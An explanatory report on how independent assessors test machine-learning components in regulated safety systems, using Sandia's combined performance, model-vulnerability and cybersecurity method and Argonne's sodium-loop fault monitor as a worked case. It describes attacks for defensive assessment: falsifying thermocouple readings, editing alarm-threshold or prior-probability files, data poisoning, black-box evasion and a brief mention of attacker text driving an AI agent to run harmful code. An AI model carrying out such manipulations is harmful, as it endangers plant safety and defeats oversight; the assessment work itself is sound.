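# Testing AI systems for regulated safety uses: combining performance, model-vulnerability and cybersecurity assessments

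## What an independent assessor has to establish

In regulated safety uses of artificial intelligence, an authority must approve the system before anyone may rely on it, because a failure could injure people. Common cases are reactor monitoring, medical diagnosis and weapons. The applicant is the organisation that seeks approval, and the authority is usually a regulator. The assessor is a person or team that examines the system, takes no part in building it, and reports to the authority.

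Assessors of older safety equipment could usually read the design. Machine learning makes that harder because developers fit a model to data instead of writing out its rules, and the model's inner workings are often hard to explain. To address this, *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Martinez and colleagues, 2023), from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, proposes three assessments within one eight-stage cycle. A performance assessment measures how well the model does its task. A model-vulnerability assessment looks for ways to make the model fail or leak information. A cybersecurity assessment looks for ways to reach or alter the software, files and networks around the model.

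### A monitor for a sodium loop

Some advanced reactors cool the core with liquid sodium instead of water. NAM's *Machine Learning Could Solve Nuclear Reactor Problem* explains that the sodium has to stay very pure to prevent corrosion and clogging. A device called a cold trap removes the impurities. Hot sodium first loses some of its heat in an economizer (a heat exchanger), then cools further in the trap, where oxides and other impurities drop out. It then flows back through the economizer, warms again and rejoins the main loop. A fan cools the trap, and its controller uses the lowest reading from 24 thermocouples (temperature sensors) inside. Heaters along the pipes keep the sodium from freezing.

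Argonne National Laboratory runs such a purification system at its Mechanisms Engineering Test Loop (METL), which circulates sodium but has no nuclear core. There it has tested PRO-AID, software that warns operators when a component or sensor goes wrong. *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025) describes how it works. Engineers calibrate a physics model of the purification system against recorded data and calculate how uncertain the model and the sensors are. In operation, the software compares the model's predictions with live readings, and a gap between the two is a symptom of a fault.

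The symptoms come from equations for the conservation of mass, momentum and energy. For each equation the software computes a residual, the difference between the value that physics predicts and the value that the sensor reports. If the residual stays outside its uncertainty band, something has broken an assumption: a sensor, a valve, the equation's own inputs. Where the plant has no sensor, the software infers the missing quantity from its neighbours and treats it as a "virtual sensor". Then it ranks the explanations by Bayes' rule:

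P(fault | symptoms) ∝ P(symptoms | fault) × P(fault)

The last term, the prior probability, is how likely the fault was before the symptoms appeared. According to Argonne National Laboratory, the user doesn't have to supply a list of candidate faults, and a large language model explains the diagnosis to the maintenance engineer. Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* adds that a separate symbolic engine confines the language model to the plant's data and models.

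PRO-AID is one component of a system that also includes thermocouples, controllers, a network, a data store, configuration files, a display, and the operator who reads the warning and follows a maintenance procedure. A warning helps only if every part of this system works, so an assessor who studies PRO-AID alone can miss important risks. Vilim and colleagues warn that the "most performant AI model might not be the safest AI-powered system", and one of their concerns is that an operator may trust the output too much.

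Argonne, Sandia and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used the monitor in a mock review, with Argonne as applicant, Sandia as assessor and the NRC as regulator. In a real review, the regulator's level of scrutiny would depend on the stakes. The NRC (2026) has been exploring a graded approach to condition monitoring that weighs the equipment's risk significance, the monitor's function, what happens if the monitor fails, and how mature the technology is.

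### How developers build a model, and what the finished product leaves out

Smith and colleagues divide the work into data collection, feature engineering and experimentation, followed by deployment. For the sodium monitor, data collection means recording temperatures, flows and heater currents while the loop runs. The developers fit the model to one part of the record, the training data, and test it on another, the evaluation data. They must not use the evaluation data for fitting, or the score will reflect how well the model has memorized those data more than how well it handles new data. Both parts must also resemble the data the monitor will receive in service. METL holds less sodium than a power reactor and moves it more slowly, so a good score on METL records strictly shows only how well the monitor performs on METL.

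In feature engineering, developers turn raw readings into inputs a model can use by filtering noise, rescaling values and dropping what looks irrelevant. Blakely, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive AI-Driven Cybersecurity Framework for Advanced Nuclear Reactor Control Systems*, tested attack detectors on METL data and reduced the record to one value every 30 seconds. This saves a lot of computing, but a ten-second disturbance may leave little or no trace.

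During experimentation, developers try many settings and keep those that score best. For a neural network, these include the number of layers and the learning rate. The comparable choices for the sodium monitor include how large a gap must be to count as a symptom and what prior probability to give each fault. Deployment then connects the data-processing code and the model to the plant. Some systems keep updating themselves after deployment, so the assessor has to evaluate a system that is still changing.

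An assessor who receives only the finished monitor can see a good deal, including the detection threshold and the preprocessing code. But the deployed software doesn't record which weeks of data the developers used for training and which for evaluation, which readings they discarded as noise, how many settings they tried on the same evaluation data before one scored well, or why they chose that threshold. Many of the evaluators' requests for information in the mock review concerned these gaps. Vilim and colleagues list requests about how the data were divided, how to set the detection threshold and the prior probabilities, how to check the uncertainty estimates, and how to decide that the monitor needs recalibration.

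The material an assessor needs from the applicant therefore depends on the assessment. Smith and colleagues rate training and evaluation data as critical for the performance and model-vulnerability assessments, meaning that neither can be completed satisfactorily without them, but as low priority for the cybersecurity assessment. They rate access to the operational environment as critical for cybersecurity and low priority for the other two. An applicant who provides only a running copy of the monitor and access to its network has therefore equipped the cybersecurity team but not the others. Documentation and access to the developers are rated medium priority for all three assessments, which is a little surprising because much of the system's history is available nowhere else. An assessor can use the data and source code to repeat the training, but can't learn from them why the developers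 made the choices they did.

### Two traditions of testing

In test and evaluation (T&E), engineers write down requirements, measure the system against them and report the result to whoever has to decide. The National Research Council's *Appendix E Glossary and Acronyms* (1998) defines one branch, developmental testing, as specification-based testing that verifies that a system meets all its specifications. Operational testing comes afterwards, with typical users and realistic conditions. A requirement for the sodium monitor might be that it names the right faulty sensor in 95 cases out of 100, with no more than one false alarm a month. (The figures are invented.)

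Cybersecurity assessment starts from the possible harm. *Red Teaming for Program Managers* (Robbins, Clem and colleagues, 2007) calls a system secure if it works "as intended and only as intended" while an adversary tries to make it do otherwise. The "only" is hard to capture in a list of requirements, because nobody can write down everything a system should not do. A red team instead examines the system as an adversary would, with permission and for defensive purposes. In the method described in Sandia National Laboratories' *Information Design Assurance Red Team*, assessors first identify "nightmare consequences" and then search for weaknesses that could lead to them.

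An attacker can disrupt a system through equipment that no one thought of as critical. Sandia National Laboratories' *Cooperative Adversarial Security Assessments* gives the example of a coal-fired power station whose smokestack scrubbers play no direct part in generating electricity. An attacker who disables them may still force the station to shut down on environmental grounds. A test of generating capacity would not have examined the scrubbers. Smith (2023), in *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Artificial Intelligence Components*, writes that cyber assessment identifies vulnerabilities and their impacts even if the system meets every specification and requirement.

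Test and evaluation can end in a pass, but a red team can only report what it found in the time it had, and it nearly always finds something. "We found specific weaknesses in every system," said Ruth Duggan, a team leader in the red team at Sandia National Laboratories, in the labs' *Keep telling yourself*. Owners who call in a red team probably have something worth attacking, so the systems her team tested were not a random sample. But if the pattern is even roughly general, an assessor cannot decide whether to refuse permission just by establishing that a weakness exists. The assessor also has to trace what harm the weakness leads to and who could exploit it.

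Someone has to decide what counts as good enough before T&E starts, but for AI that requirement may not exist yet. Vilim and colleagues leave deriving the monitor's required accuracy from its effect on plant safety to future work. An NRC working group has observed that without guidance, both applicant and evaluator find it hard to judge whether a submission is complete.

### One thermocouple, two verdicts

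Thermocouple 117 sits in the piping between the economizer and the cold trap. The heater on its section of pipe comes on when the temperature falls below a set point of 250 °C. As the thermocouple ages, it may begin to read high by a constant amount, which is the kind of fault the monitor is meant to catch. When Blakely and colleagues ran such a case through PRO-AID, several virtual sensors shifted along with the faulty reading, in a pattern the software can trace to a worn sensor. A T&E team whose requirement was "detect a biased thermocouple" would record a pass.

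If an intruder adds the bias, the reading on the operator's screen could be identical. A monitor that reports a faulty sensor has then met its requirement, but the cybersecurity assessment would record a failure, because a technician replaces a healthy thermocouple while the intruder still has access to the plant's data.

Blakely and colleagues argue that physics can separate the two cases. They added 5 °C and some noise to thermocouple 117 and applied two checks. One uses the log mean temperature difference, an average of the temperature gap between the hot and cold streams in the economizer:

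ΔT_LM = (ΔT₁ − ΔT₂) / ln(ΔT₁ / ΔT₂)

Here ΔT₁ is the hot stream's inlet temperature minus the cold stream's outlet temperature, and ΔT₂ is the hot stream's outlet temperature minus the cold stream's inlet temperature. A false reading pushes this average away from what the exchanger could physically produce. The other check compares the heater's behaviour with the temperature reading. The false reading was above 250 °C, so the heater should have switched off, but its behaviour did not match. In an ordinary sensor fault, the controller acts on the wrong reading, so the heater's behaviour agrees with it.

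A weakness of this argument is that Blakely and colleagues simulated their attacks by altering METL data, and they list a live red-team exercise as future work. In recorded data, the heater has presumably already responded to the original temperature, so its behavior will disagree with a reading altered later. If an intruder altered the reading before it reached the controller, the heater would respond to the false value, just as it does with a worn sensor. The heat-exchanger check would still raise an alarm, but a worn sensor can trigger that alarm too. Blakely and colleagues name the difficulty of telling faults from attacks as a limitation of existing physics-based methods.

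The traditions also differ in how far they can rely on average scores. In a trial separate from PRO-AID, Blakely and colleagues tested four data-driven detectors in 243 experiments, covering 12 types of attack at five levels of severity. They scored each detector by the area under its ROC curve, which is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen attack sample above a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best detector averaged 0.785 and the worst 0.580. By type of attack, the averages ranged from 0.592 to 0.739, with the highest for coordinated attacks on several sites. Blakely and colleagues regard the scores as a lower bound because they did little tuning. Better tuning might well raise all the scores, but an average suits faults, which occur regardless of the monitor's weak points, better than attacks, because an adversary can choose the type that the detector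 handles worst.

### Three questions

For the sodium monitor, then, the assessor has to answer three separate questions.

To establish whether the monitor works, the assessor needs to know how often it detects real faults in data like the data it will receive in service, whether its stated probabilities match how often it is right, and what happens when a sensor drops out.

**Can someone subvert the model?** Blakely and colleagues simulated a coordinated drift on thermocouples 117 and 119, which barely changed the log mean temperature difference. They expect other physical relations to expose the tampering because they assume attackers know only some of the relations between sensors. An assessor would want to test that assumption with an attacker who knows more. This question also covers tampering with the calibration data so that the model learns to treat a clogged trap as normal.

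An assessor also has to establish whether someone could subvert the systems around the AI model. METL's readings and set points go to a central data store, from which other programs fetch them. An intruder who can write to such a store, replace the saved model file, or raise the alarm threshold in a configuration file doesn't need to know anything about machine learning. Smith and colleagues list all three routes.

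### Why the assessor has to be independent

Smith and colleagues want the assessment team to be separate from both the system's developers and its intended users, to protect the team from "career retribution" and damaged relationships. Robbins and colleagues say more bluntly of developers who red-team their own work, "You Can't Say Your Baby is Ugly." They also point out that people find what they look for, even when they act in good faith. Someone who spent two years training a monitor to recognise worn thermocouples will tend to test it on worn thermocouples. Sandia's cyber assessors look for differences between a system as its designers defined it, as programmers implemented it and as the site configured it, and the designer is badly placed to see them.

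An independent assessor still needs the developers' help, because they hold so much of the information about the model's history. Sandia's assessors began in 1996 with a pure red-team approach and have since moved towards cooperation with system owners, who share documents and join discussions. Smith and colleagues ask the assessor to interview developers where possible, and also to retrain and re-evaluate the model independently to check the developers' conclusions.

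Independence is a matter of degree. In the mock review, Sandia's team was separate from the developers at Argonne, but both laboratories belong to the US Department of Energy. The evidence that PRO-AID can tell an attack from a fault comes from Argonne alone, and two of the people behind it, Rick Vilim and Akshay Dave, also worked on the mock application. They are open about the limits of their tests, but someone else should test whether the heater check would still work with an intruder upstream of the controller.

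## The Sandia method: three assessments in one evaluation cycle

Smith and colleagues built their evaluation cycle on a method that cyber red teams already used, and added specialists and tests for machine learning. Smith outlined the cycle in conference slides in April 2023, and the full article followed in September. The article seems to be the earliest full statement of the three-part design. The eight stages are defining the goal and scope, staffing the team, gathering information, scanning the system, assessing it in three ways, carrying out the planned attacks and tests, analysing their impact, and writing the report.

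### What the method takes from IDART

For the underlying steps, Smith and colleagues cite David Duggan's *The IDART Methodology* (Sandia National Laboratories, 2017). IDART stands for Information Design Assurance Red Team. Sandia developed the method in the mid-1990s, and Waymire was still presenting it to a university seminar in 2024, in *IDART (Information Design Assurance Red Team)*. According to Sandia's *IDART*, the assessors first describe the system's architecture and analyse its strengths and weaknesses. They then look for routes to the "nightmare consequences", and finally give the owner a prioritised list of fixes.

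Owners don't always know their worst case. In Sandia National Laboratories' *Red Team Metrics* (2008), the red team asks its sponsors for nightmare consequences during planning but sometimes discovers worse ones during the assessment. The 2023 method allows for this by having the owner list concerns at the start and later compare them with the team's findings.

IDART assessors also write profiles of likely attackers, covering their knowledge, access, resources, motivation and appetite for risk. According to *Red Team Methodology*, an archived page about IDART, one reason to write these profiles is that no single red team is likely to have the skills to imitate every adversary, so an owner worried about a particular kind of attacker may need a different team, or two teams working together. Machine learning makes this problem worse, because people who are good at breaking into industrial networks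 often don't know how to mislead a statistical model.

The biggest addition to IDART is the performance assessment. Robbins and colleagues write that design-assurance red teaming doesn't require a functional system and often brings the greatest benefit when applied to prototypes or early design documents. But assessors can't measure a learned model's accuracy from design documents, because even the developers don't know it until they have trained and tested the model. Smith and colleagues would also like assessment to start before deployment, but assessors can't complete the cycle without a working system to test.

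### Agreeing on what to worry about

To define the goal and scope, the team needs a high-level description of the system, any available information about the model, and a stakeholder who depends on the system and knows which failures would do the most damage. Specialists in machine learning and in adversarial machine learning (attacks on a model through its inputs, queries or training data) propose scenarios, and the stakeholder rates them. Robbins and colleagues suggest asking "Secure from whom and with what knowledge, skills, and tools?" The answer serves as the threat model. The team and the owner also agree on rules of engagement, which set out what the team may touch.

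Smith's slides provide a blank table for the stakeholder's concerns. An operator of the sodium loop might fill it in as follows. (The entries and ratings here, and in the later risk table, are invented.)

| Concern | Consequence if it occurs | Stakeholder rating |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor misses a clogging cold trap | Impurities stay in the sodium and corrode or block the pipes | High |
| The monitor blames a healthy thermocouple | A technician replaces a good sensor and the real problem remains | Medium |
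| The monitor raises too many false alarms | Operators stop paying attention to it | Medium |
| An outsider learns how the monitor reaches its diagnoses | An attacker can plan around it | Low |

At this point the team also notes what it won't be able to test. If the owner puts the heater controller off limits, for example, the team can't test whether Argonne's heater check still works against an intruder upstream of the controller. The team may have to reopen the scope later, most obviously if it finds a connection the rules of engagement don't cover.

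The scope and the threat model determine who should be on the team. Smith and colleagues call this team the Integrated Assessment Team and ask for experts in machine learning and adversarial machine learning who understand the domain and the system. Their list doesn't include cyber specialists, presumably because a red team already has them. For the sodium monitor, the team would also want an engineer who has run a cold trap.

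Smith's slides list the model's developer and the stakeholder as possible team members, but the article says the team should be independent of both the developers and the people who will use the system. A workable compromise would be to let the developer explain the system but not rate the findings, though neither the slides nor the article makes that distinction.

The team may also have the wrong experts. For example, a specialist in fooling image classifiers would be of limited use against PRO-AID's conservation equations. If the team learns this only when it reads the documentation, it has to recruit someone else.

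### Reading first, then scanning

The team gathers information before it interacts with the system, and often has only documentation to work from. Smith's slides emphasize the data, especially how the developers chose the model's inputs and how good the labels are. Where possible, the team also interviews developers and searches public sources for information about the model and ways to subvert it. For example, Vilim and colleagues cite two articles in *Annals of Nuclear Energy* on the type of physics-based diagnosis the sodium monitor uses, which are available to attackers as well as assessors.

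This stage produces a list of possible risks to the model, which the machine-learning specialists rate. Their ratings are provisional because they are based on the documents. If the documents describe a part of the plant outside the agreed scope, the team should raise this with the stakeholder before scanning anything.

The team then uses discovery and scanning to find where someone could affect the model. This requires access to the system, cyber specialists to probe it, and machine-learning specialists to recognise what they find. Smith suggests Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, two toolkits that penetration testers use to probe and break into networks. He divides the work into three tasks: mapping the infrastructure around the model, checking whether the system contains a machine-learning component, and finding the data pipeline, configuration files and other points of contact.

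Evaluators check whether a system contains AI because applicants do not always disclose everything, and a bought-in component could contain a model that the applicant doesn't know about. The software libraries that a program loads can reveal such a model. A program that loads PyTorch or TensorFlow, two common machine-learning libraries, probably contains a trained model or at least the means to run one.

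The result is a map of where data enters, moves, is stored and leaves. For the sodium monitor, it would run from the thermocouples through the central data store and the reasoning software to the operator's display. If the scan finds an undocumented program, such as a script that fills in missing temperatures, the team has to go back and ask the developers what it does.

### Three assessments, then the attacks

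Once the team has the map, the model details and the data, it carries out the three assessments. The performance specialists examine the data and code and retrain the model where they can. The model-vulnerability specialists choose among attacks that evade, poison, steal or misuse the model, based on the access the attacker has in the threat model. The cyber specialists check the data flows, stored files and software libraries around the model. At this stage they identify weaknesses and plan tests, and most of the attacks come later.

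The three groups could do this work under separate contracts, but each would miss some of what the others know. For example, if the performance specialists find that the monitor's diagnosis of the cold trap depends heavily on thermocouple 117, the model-vulnerability specialists know which reading to alter. If the cyber specialists then find that an intruder can overwrite that reading in the data store, the intruder doesn't need to calculate a subtle disturbance to the sensor signal. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, write that for an attacker who already has cyber access, attacking a system's AI this way is often more practical than a mathematical attack on the model.

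At this stage, the team may have to return to an earlier step if material is missing. If the performance specialists can't tell how the developers split their data, they have to go back to information gathering. If an attack depends on a file that nobody has located, the cyber specialists have to scan again.

In the next stage, exploitation and deployed performance, the team carries out its plans and records the effects on the model and on everything downstream. Smith's slides suggest different grounds for rating each group's findings:

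- For attacks on the model, the team considers how easy the attack is, how stealthy, how feasible, and how much it changes the model's output.
- For performance, it considers access to the data, whether anyone can reproduce the results, and whether the evaluation was biased.
- For cybersecurity, it looks for readable configuration files, vulnerable libraries, documented code and unsecured data stores.

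Stealth and feasibility describe an attack, while a readable configuration file is a condition that makes an attack possible. A "high" rating from the cyber specialists may therefore not mean the same as a "high" from the model-vulnerability specialists, and the slides don't define a common scale.

Smith and colleagues recommend software containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run, so that the team can experiment on a copy without damaging the production system. A container can reproduce PRO-AID but not the sodium loop, so the team needs a simulator with a working controller, or supervised time on the loop, to see how an altered temperature affects the heater.

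Smith also wants findings stated in the terms the customer's experts use. "The heater stayed off while the pipe cooled" is more useful to a plant operator than a statement about residuals. The team also has to write down what it did not evaluate. If the monitor behaves differently in the plant than it did on its own, the performance specialists need to find out why.

### From a configuration file to a clogged trap

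Impact analysis connects the technical findings to the stakeholder's concerns. The team meets the stakeholder again, matches each model risk to a concern, ranks any risks that nobody foresaw, and proposes remedies. Smith's table for this stage has columns that lead from the model to the system and then to the application. For the sodium monitor it might look like this:

| Model risk | Consequence for the model | Specialists' rating | System risk | Impact on the system | Impact on the application |
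|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder raises the alarm threshold | Gaps between prediction and reading no longer count as symptoms | High: requires only write access | The display shows no fault | Operators keep running a clogging trap | Impurities build up in the sodium |
| Intruder raises the prior probability of a sensor fault | A worn sensor outranks a clogged trap | High: requires only write access | The display names the wrong component | A technician replaces a healthy thermocouple | The trap goes on clogging |
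| Intruder shifts two thermocouples together, upstream of the controller | The readings still look consistent | Medium: requires knowledge of the physics | A cold pipe appears warm | The heater stays off | Sodium may freeze and block the pipe |
| Developers calibrated the monitor only on METL data | Its uncertainty bands don't fit a larger loop | Medium | The display shows frequent false alarms | Operators begin to ignore it | They respond late to a real fault |

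The row on prior probabilities shows why the team has to follow a risk all the way to the plant. Suppose the observed symptoms have a probability of 0.8 if the trap is clogged and 0.2 if a thermocouple is worn, and that the monitor gives both faults a prior probability of 0.05. If these are the only two explanations, Bayes' rule gives

P(clogged | symptoms) = (0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05) = 0.80

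An intruder now changes the prior probability of a worn thermocouple from 0.05 to 0.5, assuming that the monitor reads this value from a file that the intruder can edit. The calculation becomes

P(clogged | symptoms) = (0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 0.29

The monitor still raises an alarm, so it would pass a test that counts only alarms. But it now assigns a probability of about 71% to the worn sensor, and the technician goes to the wrong place.

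The stakeholder had rated a wrongly blamed thermocouple as a medium concern, assuming it would waste a technician's time. The analysis shows that it can also hide a clogged trap, which the stakeholder rated high. The stakeholder should therefore revise the rating, and the team may need to reopen the scope and look for other ways to change the ranking. Smith and colleagues allow the team to repeat any phase if the impact analysis reveals a gap.

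The Sandia method doesn't specify when to stop repeating the evaluation cycle. A team could always find another file to alter or another fault to simulate, and in practice it will probably stop when the budget runs out. An assessor working for a regulator would do well to agree in advance which gaps are serious enough to justify another round.

The final report describes any remaining gaps and the risk they leave. It also combines the records from every earlier stage, recommends ways to reduce the vulnerabilities and improve performance, and should give enough detail for someone else to reproduce the tests. Every specialist on the team needs to contribute, and if one of them can't reconstruct a result from the notes, the team should run that test again.

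### What each assessment needs

Smith and colleagues rate 14 resources by how much each assessment depends on them. "Low" means the resource is optional. "Medium" means it is nice to have, but lacking it poses little risk to the assessment. "High" means the team needs it but can find another way, usually at extra cost. "Critical" means it is indispensable.

| Resource | Cybersecurity | Performance | Model vulnerability |
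|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Model developer | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Data source code | Medium | High | High |
| Training data | Low | Critical | Critical |
| Evaluation data | Low | Critical | Critical |
| Machine-learning source code | Medium | Critical | High |
| Trained model | Medium | High | Critical |
| System inputs | High | Medium | Medium |
| Data processing | High | High | Medium |
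| Data storage | High | High | High |
| System components | Critical | Low | Low |
| Operational environment | Critical | Low | Low |
| Deployed machine-learning component | Critical | High | High |
| End users | Low | Medium | Medium |

Each assessment has three critical resources. Performance and model vulnerability share two, but cybersecurity shares none with either, because its specialists mostly need the installed system, while the others mostly need the material the developers used to make the model. An applicant who wants all three assessments done properly has to provide seven of the 14 resources, and these may well belong to different organisations. For example, a supplier may hold the data and source code while the plant's owner controls access to the equipment.

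Some of the ratings are open to question. Smith and colleagues rate the operational environment as optional for the performance assessment, but they also want assessors to compare the training data with data from where the system will be used and to retrain the model in a similar environment. They may mean that recordings from the plant are enough and that the performance specialists needn't visit. But "low" still seems too generous for the sodium monitor, because one of the main things a performance assessment has to establish is whether the monitor would work outside METL.

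The low rating for end users in the cybersecurity assessment is also doubtful. An operator who expects occasional sensor faults may accept a false diagnosis without question, and cybersecurity specialists can't trace the effect of a tampered display without knowing how operators respond to it.

### When the applicant withholds the training data

Applicants can have legitimate reasons for withholding data. Smith and colleagues mention medical records, which privacy rules prevent hospitals from sharing widely. Suppose that Argonne provided the sodium monitor, its source code and access to the loop, but not the records used to calibrate the monitor. The assessor could still learn a good deal but, by the definition of "critical", could not satisfactorily complete the performance or model-vulnerability assessment.

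The cybersecurity assessment would hardly change. The performance specialists could introduce faults of their own and count how many the monitor catches. If it caught all of 100 independent test faults, they could say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than about 3% of faults of that kind. (The bound is the value of p for which (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05.) They would have to record new data after the developers had finished calibrating the monitor, because old METL records might include cases the developers had already used, and without the calibration records the specialists couldn't check.

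They would learn much less about faults they hadn't thought to introduce. They also couldn't tell whether the developers had calibrated the monitor while the trap was already partly clogged, or had left out a season when the building was cold. PRO-AID is easier to examine than a neural network would be in this position, because an engineer can check its conservation equations without any data. But its uncertainty bands, which determine when a discrepancy counts as a symptom, come from the data.

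Access to the training data may not be "critical" for the model-vulnerability specialists. Smith and Ingram describe "black-box" attacks, in which the attacker queries a model repeatedly and uses its answers to find small changes that produce an error. These attacks don't require the training data, which a real attacker might not have either. An assessor who finds a successful attack has good evidence of a weakness. But if the search fails, the assessor can't rule out an attack by an insider who has seen the data. Poisoning is even harder to investigate, because the tampered records might be among those the applicant withheld. The team could also try to infer whether a particular record was in the training set, but it couldn't check its guesses.

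Smith and colleagues provide a rubric that rates performance risk as high, medium or low in four areas: the datasets, the evaluation of the model, its evaluation in deployment, and trust in its outputs. If the applicant doesn't provide the data, the dataset risk is automatically high. That seems a sensible default for a safety system, since otherwise an applicant could get a better rating by hiding poor data. But "high risk" can then mean either that the assessors found serious problems in the data or that they never saw it. A regulator would respond differently in each case, perhaps refusing permission in the first and asking for the records in the second, so the report has to state the reason next to the rating.

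### What the method leaves open

Smith and colleagues' cybersecurity assessment covers only what could affect the machine-learning component. They assume that someone else is carrying out a full cyber assessment of the whole system, including how an intruder gains greater privileges on a computer or keeps access after a restart. For the sodium monitor, their assessment would show what happens when an intruder edits the threshold file, but the full assessment would be needed to show whether an intruder could reach that file from an office computer. Without the full assessment, the "high" ratings for the configuration attacks in the table above depend on an untested assumption about access.

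The full assessment takes substantial work. Sandia National Laboratories uses IDART mainly for systems still in design, and has separate methods for operating networks and for networked field devices. A regulator who commissions the three assessments and assumes they fully cover cybersecurity could therefore be left with a large gap in coverage.

The more serious problem is that Smith and colleagues, who call their work an initial process, report no application to a named system. By contrast, *Red Teaming of Advanced Information Assurance Concepts*, an earlier Sandia paper, reported summary results and lessons from applying the laboratory's red-team process to five projects. The 2023 article has no comparable results to show how long the eight stages take, what they cost, or whether a combined team finds anything that three separate teams would miss. The argument that the groups benefit from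 each other's findings is plausible, but the article offers no trial results to support it. Some of Sandia's work is too sensitive to publish, so a trial may exist that outsiders can't see.

Two teams might also give the same system different ratings. The rubric uses phrases such as "significant biases" and "most or all" of a list of concerns, which assessors could reasonably interpret differently. The rubric also covers only performance, apart from a few lines on defences against attack. For the other two assessments, the team has only the short lists in Smith's slides and its own judgment.

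### Later work at Sandia

Smith and Ingram, who helped write the article, published another paper on the subject in 2025. They call the three assessments "pillars" and write that the test and evaluation community is putting the method into practice, but they don't name a system on which anyone has used it. Most of their paper expands the cybersecurity part. They survey weaknesses in ready-made models, data, software, run-time environments and hardware, and point out that attackers may want to slow a system down or flood it with false alarms instead of stealing from it. An assessor who uses both papers should probably add rows for hardware and third-party software to the resource table, which has neither. The stakeholder's list for the sodium monitor should also include a warning that arrives too late.

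Smith and Ingram also discuss AI agents, which can run commands and query databases. If an attacker's text causes an agent to run harmful code, the attacker has manipulated the model and broken into the computer in one step. The 2023 method assigns these two kinds of attack to different assessments, so the groups doing those assessments would have to plan their attacks on an agent together.

The closest the method has come to a public trial is the 2025 mock review of the sodium monitor, in which Smith was one of Sandia's evaluators. The evaluators reorganized the three assessments under five headings that match those in *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025): performance, bias and robustness, transparency, safety and security, and usability. Attacks on the model and on its infrastructure now both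 fall under safety and security, while the risk that an operator misreads or overtrusts the output has its own heading. The slides by Vilim and colleagues list the evaluators' questions and lessons, but no attacks carried out on the monitor.

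## Performance assessment: a fault detector for reactor pumps

Recirculation pumps drive water through the core of a boiling water reactor, and operators adjust the reactor's power partly by changing the flow. US plants have traditionally tested such equipment at fixed intervals. A continuous monitor could catch a fault between tests, and four NRC staff built one to learn what such software can and can't do. *Investigation of Machine Learning Approaches for Condition Monitoring* (Villarreal, Matrachisia and colleagues, 2025) describes the data, models and tests in enough detail for a reader to work through a performance assessment. It is a feasibility study and sets no regulatory position.

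### What the NRC staff built

The researchers had no plant data, so they used a full-scope simulator designed for training operators. They ran it at full power for about four hours and recorded 46 quantities once a second, for 14,878 time steps. After looking at plots of simulated pump failures, they used expert judgment to select seven of the quantities: the reactor's power and, for each of two pumps, the flow rate and the pressures at the upper and lower seals.

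The monitor consists of two neural networks. The first, the detector, is an autoencoder. It compresses a few seconds of readings into a smaller set of numbers and then tries to reconstruct the originals. Its error is the mean squared difference between the readings xᵢ and the reconstructions x̂ᵢ:

MSE = (1/N) Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

Because the network has learned only from normal operation, it should reconstruct normal readings well and unusual ones badly, so a large error raises an alarm. The second network, the classifier, then classifies the fault as one of six types: a runaway, an upper seal failure or a lower seal failure for each of the two pumps.

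To train the classifier, Villarreal and colleagues ran the simulator for 60 seconds at a time and introduced a fault after five seconds. For each type of fault they used 500 severities, from 0.1% to 50% in steps of 0.1%. They shuffled the resulting 3,000 runs and used 2,400 for training, 300 for validation (checking the model during development) and 300 for testing.

The paper reports that the classifier's accuracy "reached 99.92 percent". This figure probably measures how well the network fits its training data, since 2,398 correct answers in the 2,400 training runs would give 99.92%. It can't be the score on the 300 test runs, because one mistake would give 99.67% and no mistakes would give 100%.

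The more useful test combined the two networks. It used 27 new one-hour runs, each with a fault that began 10 to 30 minutes after the start. The detector caught all 27 faults, and the classifier identified each one correctly. Detection took 7.4 seconds on average, with a 95th percentile of 42.5 seconds.

Villarreal and colleagues then tried a seventh fault, a leaking heat exchanger tube, and the detector couldn't distinguish it from normal operation. A new classifier they trained on all seven faults did worse than the original, even on the first six. They attribute this to the seven chosen readings not capturing the leak's effect. If they are right, a bigger network or longer training wouldn't help, because the model never receives the information it needs.

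### Sandia's six steps

Smith and colleagues divide a performance assessment into six steps. This section describes what an assessor would find by following those steps if an applicant submitted the pump monitor.

| Step | What the pump study offers |
|---|---|
| Inspect the training and evaluation data | A clear account of how the staff generated and split the data |
| Compare them with data from the place of use | Nothing, because the study has no plant data |
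| Review the source code | A description of both networks, but no report of an outside review |
| Retrain and evaluate the model independently | No report of anyone doing this |
| Review explanations and uncertainty estimates | Probabilities from the classifier, with no test of whether they are right |
| Document findings, risks and remedies | A frank list of limits, including the missed leak |

The steps check whether the model works as intended, whether it is robust enough for real use, whether the developers understand and document its limits, and whether they followed good practice. The pump study does best on the third. Its developers looked for a fault that their detector would miss even though it had a perfect score, which few developers would do.

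Smith and colleagues' rubric rates risk on four axes. For a real plant, the monitor would rate as high risk on representative datasets, because nobody knows whether the simulator's data resemble the plant's. It would also rate high on deployed performance, because the study has no process for detecting when conditions change, and probably on trust, which covers explanations, uncertainty estimates and defences against attack. Model performance is harder to rate, but medium risk seems fair. Although the documentation is good, the size of the networks was an arbitrary choice, and the detector has 251,783 adjustable parameters, more than twice the 104,146 readings (7 × 14,878) it was trained on.

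The NRC may eventually have its own criteria. *Public Meeting on Digital Condition Monitoring and Maintenance and Diagnostic (M&D) Centers* (Iyengar, 2026) lists a possible framework for evaluating machine-learning monitors, covering autonomy, reliability and explainability. But the framework is for passive components, such as pipes and vessels, so it may not apply to pumps.

### Near-copies in the test data

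A test score is misleading if the test data resemble the training data more closely than future data will. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (Vieira, Bauler and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem, usually called leakage, in detectors for worn bearings, the parts that support a rotating shaft. Researchers often cut a vibration recording into short pieces and divide them at random between the training and test sets. A network can then learn to recognise each bearing and remember whether it was faulty, without learning what a fault looks like.

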